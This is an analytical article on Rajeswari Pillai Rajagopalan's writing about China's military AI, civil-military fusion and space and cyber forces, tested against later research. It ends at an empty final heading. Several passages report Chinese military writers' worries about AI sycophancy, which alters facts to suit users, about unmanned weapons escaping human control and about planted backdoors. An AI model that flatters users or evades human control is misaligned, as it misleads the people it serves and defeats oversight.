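# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on China's military AI and technology ambitions

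## Who is Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, and what is she writing about?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who has written for about two decades about China's military strategy and the technology behind it. She is a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that provides the Australian Government with ideas on defence and security. She also writes about nuclear security, Indian defence policy and the rules for outer space. In her work on China, she examines how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is adopting AI, what it can do in space and cyberspace, and how it draws on civilian companies and universities.

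The PLA has changed a great deal in that time. Around 1990, most of its equipment was of 1950s Soviet vintage. In *The Sino-Russian partnership*, Rajagopalan (2026) puts China's official defence budget at about US$7.7 billion in 1995 and almost US$250 billion in 2025. She lists two domestically developed fifth-generation fighters and several types of hypersonic missile among the results. In most of her work, she examines what this growth means for nearby countries, at first India and more recently Australia.

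### From New Delhi to Canberra

Early in her career, she was a research officer at the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses, a New Delhi think tank funded by India's defence ministry. From 2003 to 2007 she was an assistant director at the National Security Council Secretariat, which supports India's senior body for security policy, according to her ASPI biography. India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still dispute it, so an Indian official has practical reasons to ask what a new Chinese weapon could do to India. Her later writing keeps some of this practical focus, and tends to move quickly from a Chinese capability to what other governments should do about it.

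She then joined the Observer Research Foundation, another New Delhi think tank, and rose to direct its Centre for Security, Strategy & Technology. While there, she served from July 2018 to July 2019 as technical adviser to a United Nations group of governmental experts on preventing an arms race in outer space. That work probably explains why she treats anti-satellite weapons as an arms-control problem as well as a military threat. In her 2026 report, she writes that China's anti-satellite test of January 2007 arguably led the United States and India to resume their own tests.

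At ASPI her readers are mainly Australian, and her advice has changed to suit them. The 2026 report ends with a call for Canberra to spend more on defence and maintain the American alliance. She writes to persuade governments, so her texts are policy argument as well as description.

### What she has written

The texts that bear most directly on China's military technology are these:

- *The Dragon's Fire: Chinese Military Strategy and Its Implications for Asia* (2009), a book.
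- "The Trouble With China's Edge in the AI Arms Race" (August 2018), a column in The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, in which she warns that China's progress in AI should concern the region.
- A paper of September 2020 on China's military use of space.
- *AI Chips for China Face Additional US Restrictions* (April 2024), a column on American export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
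- "China's Cyber Power Grab in Space" (2025), a commentary in *The Monthly Roundup*, a special edition of an ASPI newsletter.
- *The Sino-Russian partnership* (March 2026), an ASPI report on joint exercises and the arms trade between the two countries.
- *Pressure Points Part 3*, by Keary, Rajagopalan and Cohen (2026), an ASPI report on China's security activity in the Pacific and Indian oceans.

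Rajagopalan wrote a weekly column for The Diplomat from 2018 to 2024, and the magazine's author page shows how widely it ranged. Between 29 February and 26 April 2024 she published ten pieces, including the chip column and others on India's submarines, undersea cables, a Himalayan road tunnel, a missile test and weapons of mass destruction in space. It would be unreasonable to expect original research from columns written at that pace, including the 2018 one on AI. Her two ASPI reports of 2026 are longer and carry full notes, but neither is about AI. Her case on military AI therefore rests mostly on short commentary, while she has written at greater length about space, where she also has more professional experience.

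She has also edited two special issues on technology and future warfare, in 2022 and 2024. The Observer Research Foundation produced both with the journal *Global Policy*. She may not share her contributors' conclusions, so their essays are poor evidence of her own views.

### How she works

Rajagopalan works from open sources, mostly in English. Her 2025 commentary is typical in this respect. It starts from a Bloomberg report that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the American satellite company Viasat. She adds a warning from the US cybersecurity agency and an article by two ASPI writers, and supports her reading of Chinese intentions with a 2012 PLA textbook. In the report on China and Russia, she takes her counts of military exercises from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, her arms-trade figures from the Stockholm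 International Peace Research Institute, and other material from the *Wall Street Journal* and the English pages of China's defence ministry. Keary and colleagues also link to the English editions of China's defence white papers.

Her account of the PLA's inner workings relies on specialists who read Chinese, including the American researchers Elsa Kania, John Costello and Mark Stokes. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of Chinese military AI, is based on an extensive review of Chinese-language government plans, articles by military scholars, technical publications and press reports. Rajagopalan's contribution is usually to ask what such findings mean for India, Australia or the region.

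This method is good for establishing what China has declared and visibly done. A white paper is reliable evidence of the tasks that Beijing publicly gives its forces. The 2015 paper, for example, added the protection of China's overseas interests to the PLA's duties. Counting also works well, because anyone can check the result and it doesn't depend on guessing at motives. The exercise data show that China and Russia held no joint exercises in some years of the decade after 2003, but held 14 in 2024, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

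It is much weaker on what the PLA can do. Official figures are a poor guide even to spending. The official budget for 2025 is almost US$250 billion, but Rajagopalan cites an unofficial estimate of US$471 billion for 2024. The larger gap is performance in war. The PLA has not fought a war since it attacked Vietnam in 1979, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how its new weapons would do in combat. Her evidence comes from other countries' wars and is mixed. Chinese fighters and air-to-air missiles appeared to work well for Pakistan against India, although surprise may have helped, while Chinese air-defence equipment looked questionable in Pakistan and Venezuela.

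Official statements also reveal little about how China makes decisions. Keary and colleagues concede that while China's published documents signal its intent, opaque internal processes, highly centralised in Xi Jinping, shape much of what it does.

Reading in Chinese can fill part of this gap. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely examined the 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military and that its AI systems were not trustworthy enough to use. The white papers give a more confident picture. Bresnick cautions that the writers may not know the PLA's latest systems and that censorship may have removed the bluntest criticism. So the Chinese literature gives a better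 view of the internal debate, but it doesn't settle how capable the PLA is either.

Repeating a specialist's finding also adds no new evidence for it. If Kania reports something in 2017 and Rajagopalan cites it in 2018, there is still only one piece of evidence. Kania described her study as initial and not comprehensive, and a short column has little room for such warnings.

The 2026 report also contains small mistakes. It says that the old Soviet carrier *Varyag* became China's first aircraft carrier, the *Shandong*. The *Varyag* became the *Liaoning*; the *Shandong* is a later ship that China built itself. The report also attributes the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea to the International Court of Justice, but a separate arbitral tribunal in The Hague issued it. Neither mistake affects her argument, but they are a reason to check her technical details against the original source.

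### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Three Chinese terms recur in this literature. Bresnick explains that Chinese doctrine describes the PLA's modernisation as three successive but often overlapping phases. *Mechanization* means equipping the force with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. *Informatization* means using information technology to improve command, guide precise strikes and operate in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. *Intelligentization* means, broadly, applying AI and other advanced technologies to defence. *Informatized warfare* is war in which networks, sensors and information decide the outcome, and *intelligentized warfare* is the next stage, in which AI supports or automates sensing, decisions and weapons.

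An attack on a warship shows the difference. Mechanization provides the missile and the truck that launches it. With informatization, a satellite finds the ship and a data network sends its position to the launch crew in time for them to hit it. With intelligentization, software picks out the ship in satellite images, recommends which battery should fire, and may steer the missile in its final approach. Parts of this last stage already exist in some form. Bresnick cites earlier research from his centre that found the PLA was acquiring AI for target recognition, and he reports that the PLA is developing neural networks to guide missiles.

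The official dates are reasonably clear, at least for the two later terms:

| Term | When it entered official use |
| --- | --- |
| Informatization | Shaped PLA thinking from the 1990s; a main focus of preparation from 2013, under Xi |
| Intelligentization | Xi's speech to the Party Congress in October 2017; then the 2019 defence white paper and the 14th Five-Year Plan |

In his 2017 speech, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. All three phases were therefore under way at once, and the Five-Year Plan explicitly called for their "integrated development". Rajagopalan's 2009 book dates from the informatization period, and her first column on AI appeared ten months after Xi's speech.

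It is less certain how firmly the PLA has settled on a doctrine of intelligentized warfare. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that it did so in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University that presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. But a university's book is weaker evidence than an order or a regulation, and Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war. He thinks both terms are deliberately vague. When Rajagopalan or any other analyst writes that China is preparing for intelligentized warfare, readers can infer the direction China is taking but very little about which systems are in service.

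### Civil-military fusion

The fourth term, *civil-military fusion*, which many writers call military-civil fusion, is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military strength, and making military research serve the civilian economy. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Kania (2023) describes the aim as a deep integration of the civilian and military economies, so that they share equipment, data, capital and people. The policy matters most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Examples include AI chips and navigation satellites. Private companies lead in much of this field, and the PLA cannot get what it needs from the old state-owned arms makers alone.

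An earlier Chinese policy, usually translated as civil-military *integration*, had similar goals but stalled. Kania blames weak coordination at the top, an arms industry that admitted few newcomers, and poor sharing of resources. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* and Singh (2026), writing in India, both date the formal launch of fusion as a national strategy to 2015. The Party, the government and the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the PLA, issued a joint policy document in 2016. In 2017 Xi became head of a new central commission for fusion, and the Party wrote the policy into its constitution that October. A more detailed strategy outline followed in 2018, but Beijing has never published all of it.

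In 2017, for example, the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a small unit in Shenzhen, apparently modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The Shenzhen unit publishes problems the military wants solved, runs competitions and works with commercial firms on short deadlines. Its projects have included drone swarms.

Kania is cautious about the results. Local governments and ministries announced funds worth tens of billions of yuan between about 2016 and 2020, but announced funds are not always invested. Progress has been better in new industries than in traditional arms-making. She expected the share of Chinese technology companies that work actively with the PLA to stay limited in the near term. She writes that the state could force a company to hand over its technology, but that coercion is unlikely to work as a general method and Chinese policy has relied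 mainly on incentives. A Chinese firm's strength in AI is therefore a potential military asset, but showing that the PLA is using it requires separate evidence, such as a contract or a joint laboratory.

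## What does she say about China's military AI, and does the evidence support her?

Rajagopalan's main statement on Chinese AI is her August 2018 column for The Diplomat, "The Trouble With China's Edge in the AI Arms Race". She says in it that China was catching up with the United States in AI and was probably already ahead in data, which she considers especially important. She also says that China's civilian strength in AI would spread to the PLA. Later evidence supports the claim about the PLA much better than the claim about data.

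### The argument of the 2018 column

Rajagopalan starts with market share, noting that by some accounts the United States had around 40 percent of the global AI market, with China, Israel, Germany, Canada and Russia catching up fast. But she thinks the amount of data a country can gather is arguably a better indicator. By that measure she puts China "possibly well ahead", because of its size and because privacy laws limit what companies in democracies can collect. She takes the point about privacy from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

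She then lists signs of momentum. China published more than 41,000 AI papers between 2011 and 2015, almost twice as many as the United States. It was ahead in patent applications, and the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu were investing heavily. Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, had announced $16 billion in AI funding. The central government wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

She has "little doubt" that China's progress will reach the military, and cites three new centres as evidence: one at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, one at the National Defense University, and a laboratory for military intelligence at Tsinghua University, a leading civilian university. She also writes that China was planning large robotic submarines for the 2020s that could lay mines, scout, and make suicide attacks on aircraft carriers, and was reportedly converting Type 59 tanks, a 1950s design,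 into unmanned vehicles. Her evidence on the tanks is thin. It consists of state television footage in which the main gun wasn't visible and the opinion of Indian analysts that an armed version was only a matter of time. She concludes that such systems would give China "a huge edge" if it deployed them successfully, and would probably set off a regional arms race.

The column also contains a good reason to doubt its title. She quotes Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, who estimated that China's AI capabilities were "only about half those of the US". Ding thought the United States was ahead in hardware design, algorithmic research and commercial links. But one paragraph later, she refers to "China's lead in AI". She warns against hasty conclusions but doesn't reconcile this lead with Ding's estimate. She probably thought China was behind overall, ahead in data, and moving quickly.

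### Do data, papers and patents measure military AI?

Data is the most important part of her argument. Personal data, such as photographs, payments and messages, helps build face recognition, speech recognition and advertising systems. But a navy that wants software to find submarines needs data that a billion phone users don't produce: sonar recordings of submarines, preferably the enemy's, made in many kinds of water and labeled to identify the sounds.

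Chinese military writers have made much the same complaint. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Some contributors pointed out that intercepted communications and reconnaissance data arrive without labels, and that enemies deliberately mix in false information. They argued that methods that succeed with civilian data, as in speech recognition and self-driving cars, have limits in war. The Chinese journal articles that Bresnick studied contain similar worries about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses its data, and about the high-end sensors it needs to gather more.

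For the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked publications. The articles' writers identified data scarcity as one of the main gaps, about seven years after Rajagopalan named data as China's advantage.

The PLA's procurement requests are consistent with this. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined requests the PLA sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. They included projects to record the ocean's normal background noise and map its salinity and temperature. A navy needs these baselines before it can pick out a submarine as unusual, and the PLA was still paying people to collect them.

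Personal data does matter for some military tasks. The same study found requests for cameras that can recognise people wearing masks, and for tools that analyse people's online activity to influence them. China's experience of watching its own population probably gives it an advantage in securing bases and monitoring soldiers. It should help less with influencing people in Taiwan or the United States, whose data Chinese companies mostly don't hold.

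Her other indicators are weaker still. The number of papers shows roughly how large a research community is, but not how important its results are. The figure of 41,000 also covers all AI research and stops three years before she wrote. A patent application shows that someone wanted legal protection for an idea, which may or may not work. Kania's caution that announced funds are not always invested also applies to Tianjin's $16 billion. These indicators were worth reporting in 2018 as signs that China was training researchers and spending money, but they are very little help in judging whether a particular missile or sonar works better.

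### Computing power and the quality of models

Rajagopalan's list omits the computing power to train AI models and the quality of the resulting models, which now seem more important than anything on it. Ding's estimate partly covered both, since he counted hardware and algorithms. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips from two of them, Nvidia and AMD, as well as for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its models on American hardware. US export controls on chips matter to the PLA because of this dependence.

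One PLA Daily author in Takagi's sample thought there might be a way around the need for data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. If AI could learn war this way, computing power would matter much more than data collection. The comparison is doubtful because nobody can simulate a war exactly, as a computer can a board game.

In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is hard to compare a lag of some months with Ding's "half", but the race looks closer than he thought it was in 2018. China still doesn't have the overall edge that the column's title gives it.

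A delay of some months may not matter much to the PLA. Software that picks out a ship in a radar image doesn't need the newest language model, and a slightly outdated general model can still summarise reports or write code. Probasco and colleagues also warn that the American lead in models doesn't mean the US military will be better at deploying AI. The US may also be losing some of that lead. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers in China have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

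### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

Rajagopalan saw early that the link between civilian and military AI would be important. She writes in a 2018 column that China wanted AI to serve civilian and military purposes together on a large scale. By contrast, the Kremlin was closely directing Russia's efforts, and the United States was then looking to AI mainly for tasks such as logistics and the analysis of public data. She doesn't use the term civil-military fusion there, but elsewhere she describes the PLA's Space Engineering University as a testing ground for the policy. The 2018 column doesn't explain how a company's software would reach a military unit.

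Ordinarily, a PLA unit publishes a description of what it wants to buy, companies and universities bid, and the winner delivers. The contracts are usually small. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Companies still have reasons to bid. A firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid on secret ones, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies and some prestige.

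These contracts also provide the best evidence for her second claim. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. Close to three-quarters of the 338 were what McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions in the group. Two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010. Purchases also rose, from 1,039 notices in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

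However, the older suppliers still dominate the top of the list. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, such as the state electronics group CETC, and 25 organisations won 23 percent of all the contracts. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the youngest firms. The data has problems, too. Many of the "nontraditional" companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, and secret contracts don't appear at all.

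McFaul and colleagues describe China's attempts to increase competition in its arms industry as a mixed success, and they can't tell whether fusion policy caused the growth in new suppliers. Some of these companies might have sold to the PLA anyway because it was buying. Kania told the US commission in 2023 that fusion was unlikely to produce the seamless integration the Party wants, but was still a "critical enabler" of China's military rise. The contract data fits Kania's judgement well.

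Open-weight models provide another route, since a military unit can download them and run them on its own servers without a contract or even the developer's knowledge. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives on this kind of use. Procurement records showed the PLA looking for servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA had also explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and run AI agents. Other uses ranged from simulated cyberattacks to medical records.

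The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure, so they have a motive to stress such links. The procurement records are stronger evidence than the visits.

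### What the PLA wants from AI

The CSET study of procurement requests gives the most detailed public view of what the PLA is trying to obtain. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests, and read a large part of them by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They give no totals for each type of technology because many requests were too vague or covered several types.

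The requests Probasco and colleagues describe are often surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 drones or other aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and text, built from material in at least ten languages. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, which the researchers see as an attempt to counter American strengths at sea. The PLA also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement.

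Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. They define "AI-related" to include data collection and hardware that might support AI, and they found no requests for major weapons systems, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They also couldn't tell whether any requests led to a working product that the PLA adopted. The original documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the translations.

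The study supports Rajagopalan's broad expectation that the PLA would try to use AI widely, particularly at sea. It doesn't test what she wrote about robotic submarines and tanks, because Probasco and colleagues left most requests for autonomous vehicles to later papers.

### What Chinese military writers hope for and fear

PLA publications show how officers and military scholars think AI should be used, or at least what they are allowed to say about it in public. The RAND study found that these publications concentrate on *kill chains*, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The aim is to complete these steps faster by using information from several services and groups of machines that work together. In the period Wang and colleagues studied, PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on this subject, some by members of combat units. Logistics also came up often, such as software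 to speed up warehouses and deliveries to the front.

The 2023 articles have a similar emphasis. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, found that 132 of the 370 articles referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common use was military decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), operations to influence people's thinking (14), and battlefield awareness (10). Some authors expected AI first to advise commanders, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions in battle.

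Others in the same newspaper worried that unmanned weapons could escape human control, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fast machines could start or escalate a war before political leaders had time to react. Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI even though it knows it may be overestimating the technology.

Wang and colleagues report something different. The writers in their sample recognised practical problems, including commanders who don't understand AI and hidden "backdoors" that an enemy could exploit, but said little about escalation or AI acting outside human control. The two studies cover different years and only partly overlapping publications, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The journal articles Bresnick studied also include fears of escalation, so it would be wrong to say that Chinese military writers in general ignore the danger.

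The theme of human control hasn't faded since then, either. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles about AI increased from 967 to 2,513, while the number stating that a human commander keeps the final authority over AI grew slightly faster, from 45 to 153. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper also called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

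Lim points out that nothing appears in PLA Daily without official approval. The articles therefore show the PLA's public position rather than officers' private beliefs. Rajagopalan's column and later commentary discuss military AI and informatized operations but don't analyse intelligentized warfare by name, so this debate about doctrine is among other analysts.

### How much AI is in service?

*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, concludes that open sources don't show accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Unmanned systems are the clearest visible use. PLA researchers next want AI that helps command battles, but the chapter describes this as a distant prospect.

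Chinese leaders also describe the work as unfinished. Citing the state news agency Xinhua, Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system" at a Politburo study session in late July 2026. Xi also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. The authors Bresnick reviewed had complained about weak testing several years earlier.

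Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI can make up for some of their weaknesses. Rajagopalan, writing in 2018, didn't consider this motive for Xi's interest. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who led its Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. If Lim is right, the PLA may come to rely on AI for command before it has solved the data and testing problems that its own writers describe.

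## How does she think China uses space and cyber operations for military ends?

Satellites supply much of the data that the PLA wants its AI systems to sort. Rajagopalan's fullest account of them is the September 2020 paper she wrote for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force. It covers the foreign wars that led the PLA to value space, China's satellites, its anti-satellite weapons, and the organisation that ran its space forces. In her 2025 commentary, she adds that China increasingly uses cyber operations to gain power in space. Public evidence supports her account of the satellites and weapons well, but there is much less evidence on whether China has ever used a cyber attack against a satellite.

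### Lessons from Iraq and Yugoslavia

Rajagopalan treats the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia as turning points in Chinese military thinking. In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia until its government gave way. Satellites carried messages, found targets and helped forecast the weather in both wars, and by 1999 American bombers could drop GPS-guided bombs. Rajagopalan reports that Chinese writers credited space systems with large shares of the communications, surveillance and weather data.

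Such shares measure how much information passed through satellites, not how much the satellites helped the Americans. But they are good evidence of what impressed Chinese readers. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Perceptions of and Reactions to U.S. Military Activities* supports her here. PLA researchers who studied the Gulf War, Kosovo and Afghanistan focused on how satellites improved communications, precision guidance and intelligence. They didn't begin to consider which orbits the satellites used until later, as American planners discussed how to make their space systems survive an attack.

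The PLA could conclude that it needed its own satellites and that American forces would be in trouble without theirs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, collected evidence of the second conclusion for its 2011 annual report. One witness quoted a Chinese defence analyst who thought that, for countries unable to beat the United States with tanks and planes, attacking its space system might be "an irresistible and most tempting choice". An American defence official told the commission that the United States would probably always rely more on space than China, because a war between them would be close to China's coast and far from America's.

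### The satellites and what they do

Rajagopalan's count of Chinese satellites includes three families with military uses:

- *Gaofen* ("high resolution") satellites take detailed images of the Earth. They belong to a civilian programme, but a camera that can survey a port can also photograph the warships in it.
- *Yaogan* ("remote sensing") satellites carry cameras, radar or radio receivers. China gives them civilian descriptions, while foreign analysts consider many of them military.
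- *Beidou* is China's equivalent of GPS. It tells troops, ships and missiles where they are, and China completed its global network in the summer of 2020, shortly before her paper came out.

The 2011 report explains how different satellites could work together to target a ship at sea. Three satellites flying as a group pick up the ship's radar or radio signals and locate it by triangulation. A radar satellite, which can see at night and through cloud, then images the ship and its wake, and analysts can work out the ship's speed and heading from the image. The PLA can send this information to an anti-ship ballistic missile in flight to correct its course. The commission thought at the time that the system appeared to be operational.

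It also found serious gaps. China had few communications and weather satellites, its Beidou network was incomplete, and the cameras on its military satellites were less sharp than those on commercial ones. Buried fibre-optic cables made up for some of this on the mainland, but ships couldn't use them.

China has since greatly expanded its satellite fleet. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2011 table of satellites that might help with targeting lists 19. According to the commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025), China launched more than 1,000 satellites of all kinds over the following decade or so. Many of these are civilian, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But more satellites usually means shorter gaps between observations of a target, which gives a moving ship less time to disappear.

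A count like Rajagopalan's can't show whether the information reaches a missile crew in time. That depends on ground stations, software and cooperation between units, which are much harder to see from outside.

### Weapons against satellites

The later part of the 2020 paper deals with *counterspace capabilities*, the means of disrupting, damaging or destroying another state's satellites or the ground systems and links they depend on. China had been testing such means for some 15 years by then. The commission's 2011 report lists several early demonstrations, and they differ a lot in how certain they are:

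| Date | Reported event | How certain is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2005 | Tests of satellite jamming | Rests on media reports |
| August–September 2006 | A laser temporarily blinded US reconnaissance satellites | Rests on media reports; the Union of Concerned Scientists offered another interpretation |
| January 2007 | A missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite | Well established |
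| January 2010 | An interceptor hit a ballistic missile | Well established, but hitting a satellite is a different and easier task |
| June–August 2010 | Two Chinese satellites manoeuvred close together and apparently bumped | China may have been practising for its space station |

The drawback of missiles is the debris they create, which Chinese satellites also have to fly through. Debris from the 2007 test made up 14 percent of the roughly 22,000 man-made objects that the US military was tracking in orbit, and caused about 700 of the 1,983 collision warnings it issued in 2010. In April 2011 the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in an escape capsule as one piece passed.

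Chinese military writers distinguish between "hard" attacks, which destroy or permanently disable a target, and "soft" ones, whose effects are temporary or reversible. Jamming a satellite's signal is a soft attack, and so is breaking into a ground station's computers, unless the intruder then orders the satellite to destroy itself. *Military Astronautics*, a Chinese book that the commission relied on heavily, notes that hitting a satellite with a missile is obvious, easy to trace and messy. It favors lasers, microwaves and similar weapons for attacks on the satellites themselves.

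By 2025, the commission reported, the PLA had fielded counterspace weapons on the ground and in space. Ordinary space technology can also be useful in an attack. In her 2025 commentary, Rajagopalan recommends an article on a Chinese satellite that refuelled another in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, which she calls a first. She considers refuelling mostly defensive because it keeps satellites working longer. But a spacecraft that can dock with a friendly satellite may be able to grab or damage an enemy's, and observers on the ground may not know its purpose until it is used.

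### The Strategic Support Force

At the end of 2015 the PLA brought its space, cyber and electronic warfare units together in the new Strategic Support Force. Saxena (2025) explains in *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation*, a study from the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore, that these units had belonged to separate parts of the old General Staff Department. They had become overspecialised and shared almost nothing with each other.

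There was a good case for combining space, cyber and electronic warfare units. Suppose the PLA wants to cut off a satellite that carries messages for an American fleet. Space specialists know where the satellite is and which ground stations control it. Cyber specialists may be able to get into those stations' computers, and electronic warfare units can jam the radio link. If the three don't coordinate, the jamming might shut down the link that the cyber specialists are using.

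In 2020 Rajagopalan thought the integration looked "quite effective". She also recorded doubts, including the view that the force's two main departments, for space and networks, might eventually separate.

They did separate less than four years later, when China disbanded the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024 and replaced it with three organisations under the Central Military Commission. The space department became the Aerospace Force and the network department became the Cyberspace Force. The third organisation, the Information Support Force, was new and runs the networks that connect the rest of the PLA.

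Rajagopalan and Saxena interpret the break-up of the Strategic Support Force differently. Rajagopalan wrote in 2025 that it reflects an "increasingly potent and elevated role" for cyber and electronic warfare. She didn't return to her earlier judgement that the integration was working, although the break-up is a reason to doubt it. Saxena calls the attempt to put everything under one umbrella "a failed experiment". She thinks the force developed the silos it was supposed to remove, and cites a 2022 report from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, which found that the force's two departments still had overlapping but separate functions.

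The failed experiment is one of three possible reasons Saxena gives. The second, which is close to Rajagopalan's view, is that the new forces give the Central Military Commission direct control over the areas it considers decisive in modern war. The third is corruption. The force's former commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view, which led to speculation about graft, though China has confirmed nothing. Removing his post let the commission see more closely how the units spend their money.

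The new reporting line is weak evidence for Rajagopalan's reading, because the Strategic Support Force already answered to the Central Military Commission. A rise in rank is better evidence, and Saxena writes that the Aerospace and Cyberspace forces now rank a level above the departments they replaced. Larger budgets, or cyber officers in senior joint commands, would further support her reading. Evidence that the Strategic Support Force was a failed experiment would include internal complaints that space and cyber units couldn't exchange data, or a decision to move jobs to other units.

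Burke, in *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission*, found that by February 2026 most of the units that supply satellite information to troops had moved from the Aerospace Force to the Information Support Force. The move was meant to remove "bottlenecks" that slowed the combining of data from different sensors, which suggests that their predecessor had not fully solved this problem.

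But the move also frees the Aerospace Force to plan offensive and defensive operations, which is consistent with Rajagopalan's view. Burke couldn't establish whether the PLA intends to complete the transfer. Base 35, which handles mapping and weather data, may still serve both forces.

The two readings are compatible, since the PLA may have separated these units both because they had become more important and because the combined force was serving them badly. Saxena's better explains why the PLA abandoned a structure it had created only eight years earlier. Rajagopalan covers the break-up in two sentences of her commentary and doesn't consider failure or corruption as a cause.

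The split may not fix the problem either, because the people who jam signals, hack networks and track satellites now work for different organisations again, and someone has to coordinate them. When Xi inspected the Information Support Force in December 2024, he told its officers to focus on integrating data and using it effectively.

### Why attack a satellite through its computers?

In the 2025 commentary, Rajagopalan argues that many states, including China, are moving towards electronic and cyber weapons because they cost less than missiles, the attacker can plausibly deny using them, and the victim may not be able to tell an attack from a technical fault.

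The last point matters more in space than on the ground. A technician can take apart an office computer that fails, but when a satellite stops responding, its operators have only the data it sent before the failure and the ground station's records. The cause could be a software error, radiation, a broken part or an intruder. By contrast, early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch within moments.

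The Chinese writers' dislike of attacks that are messy and easy to trace supports her argument. But cyber attacks have disadvantages that she doesn't discuss. An attacker may need months to get into a network, can lose access whenever the operator updates its software, and may not know whether an attack has worked. Deniability makes a weapon less useful for deterrence, because a government can't easily threaten others with a weapon it denies having.

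### How firmly do her cases point to China?

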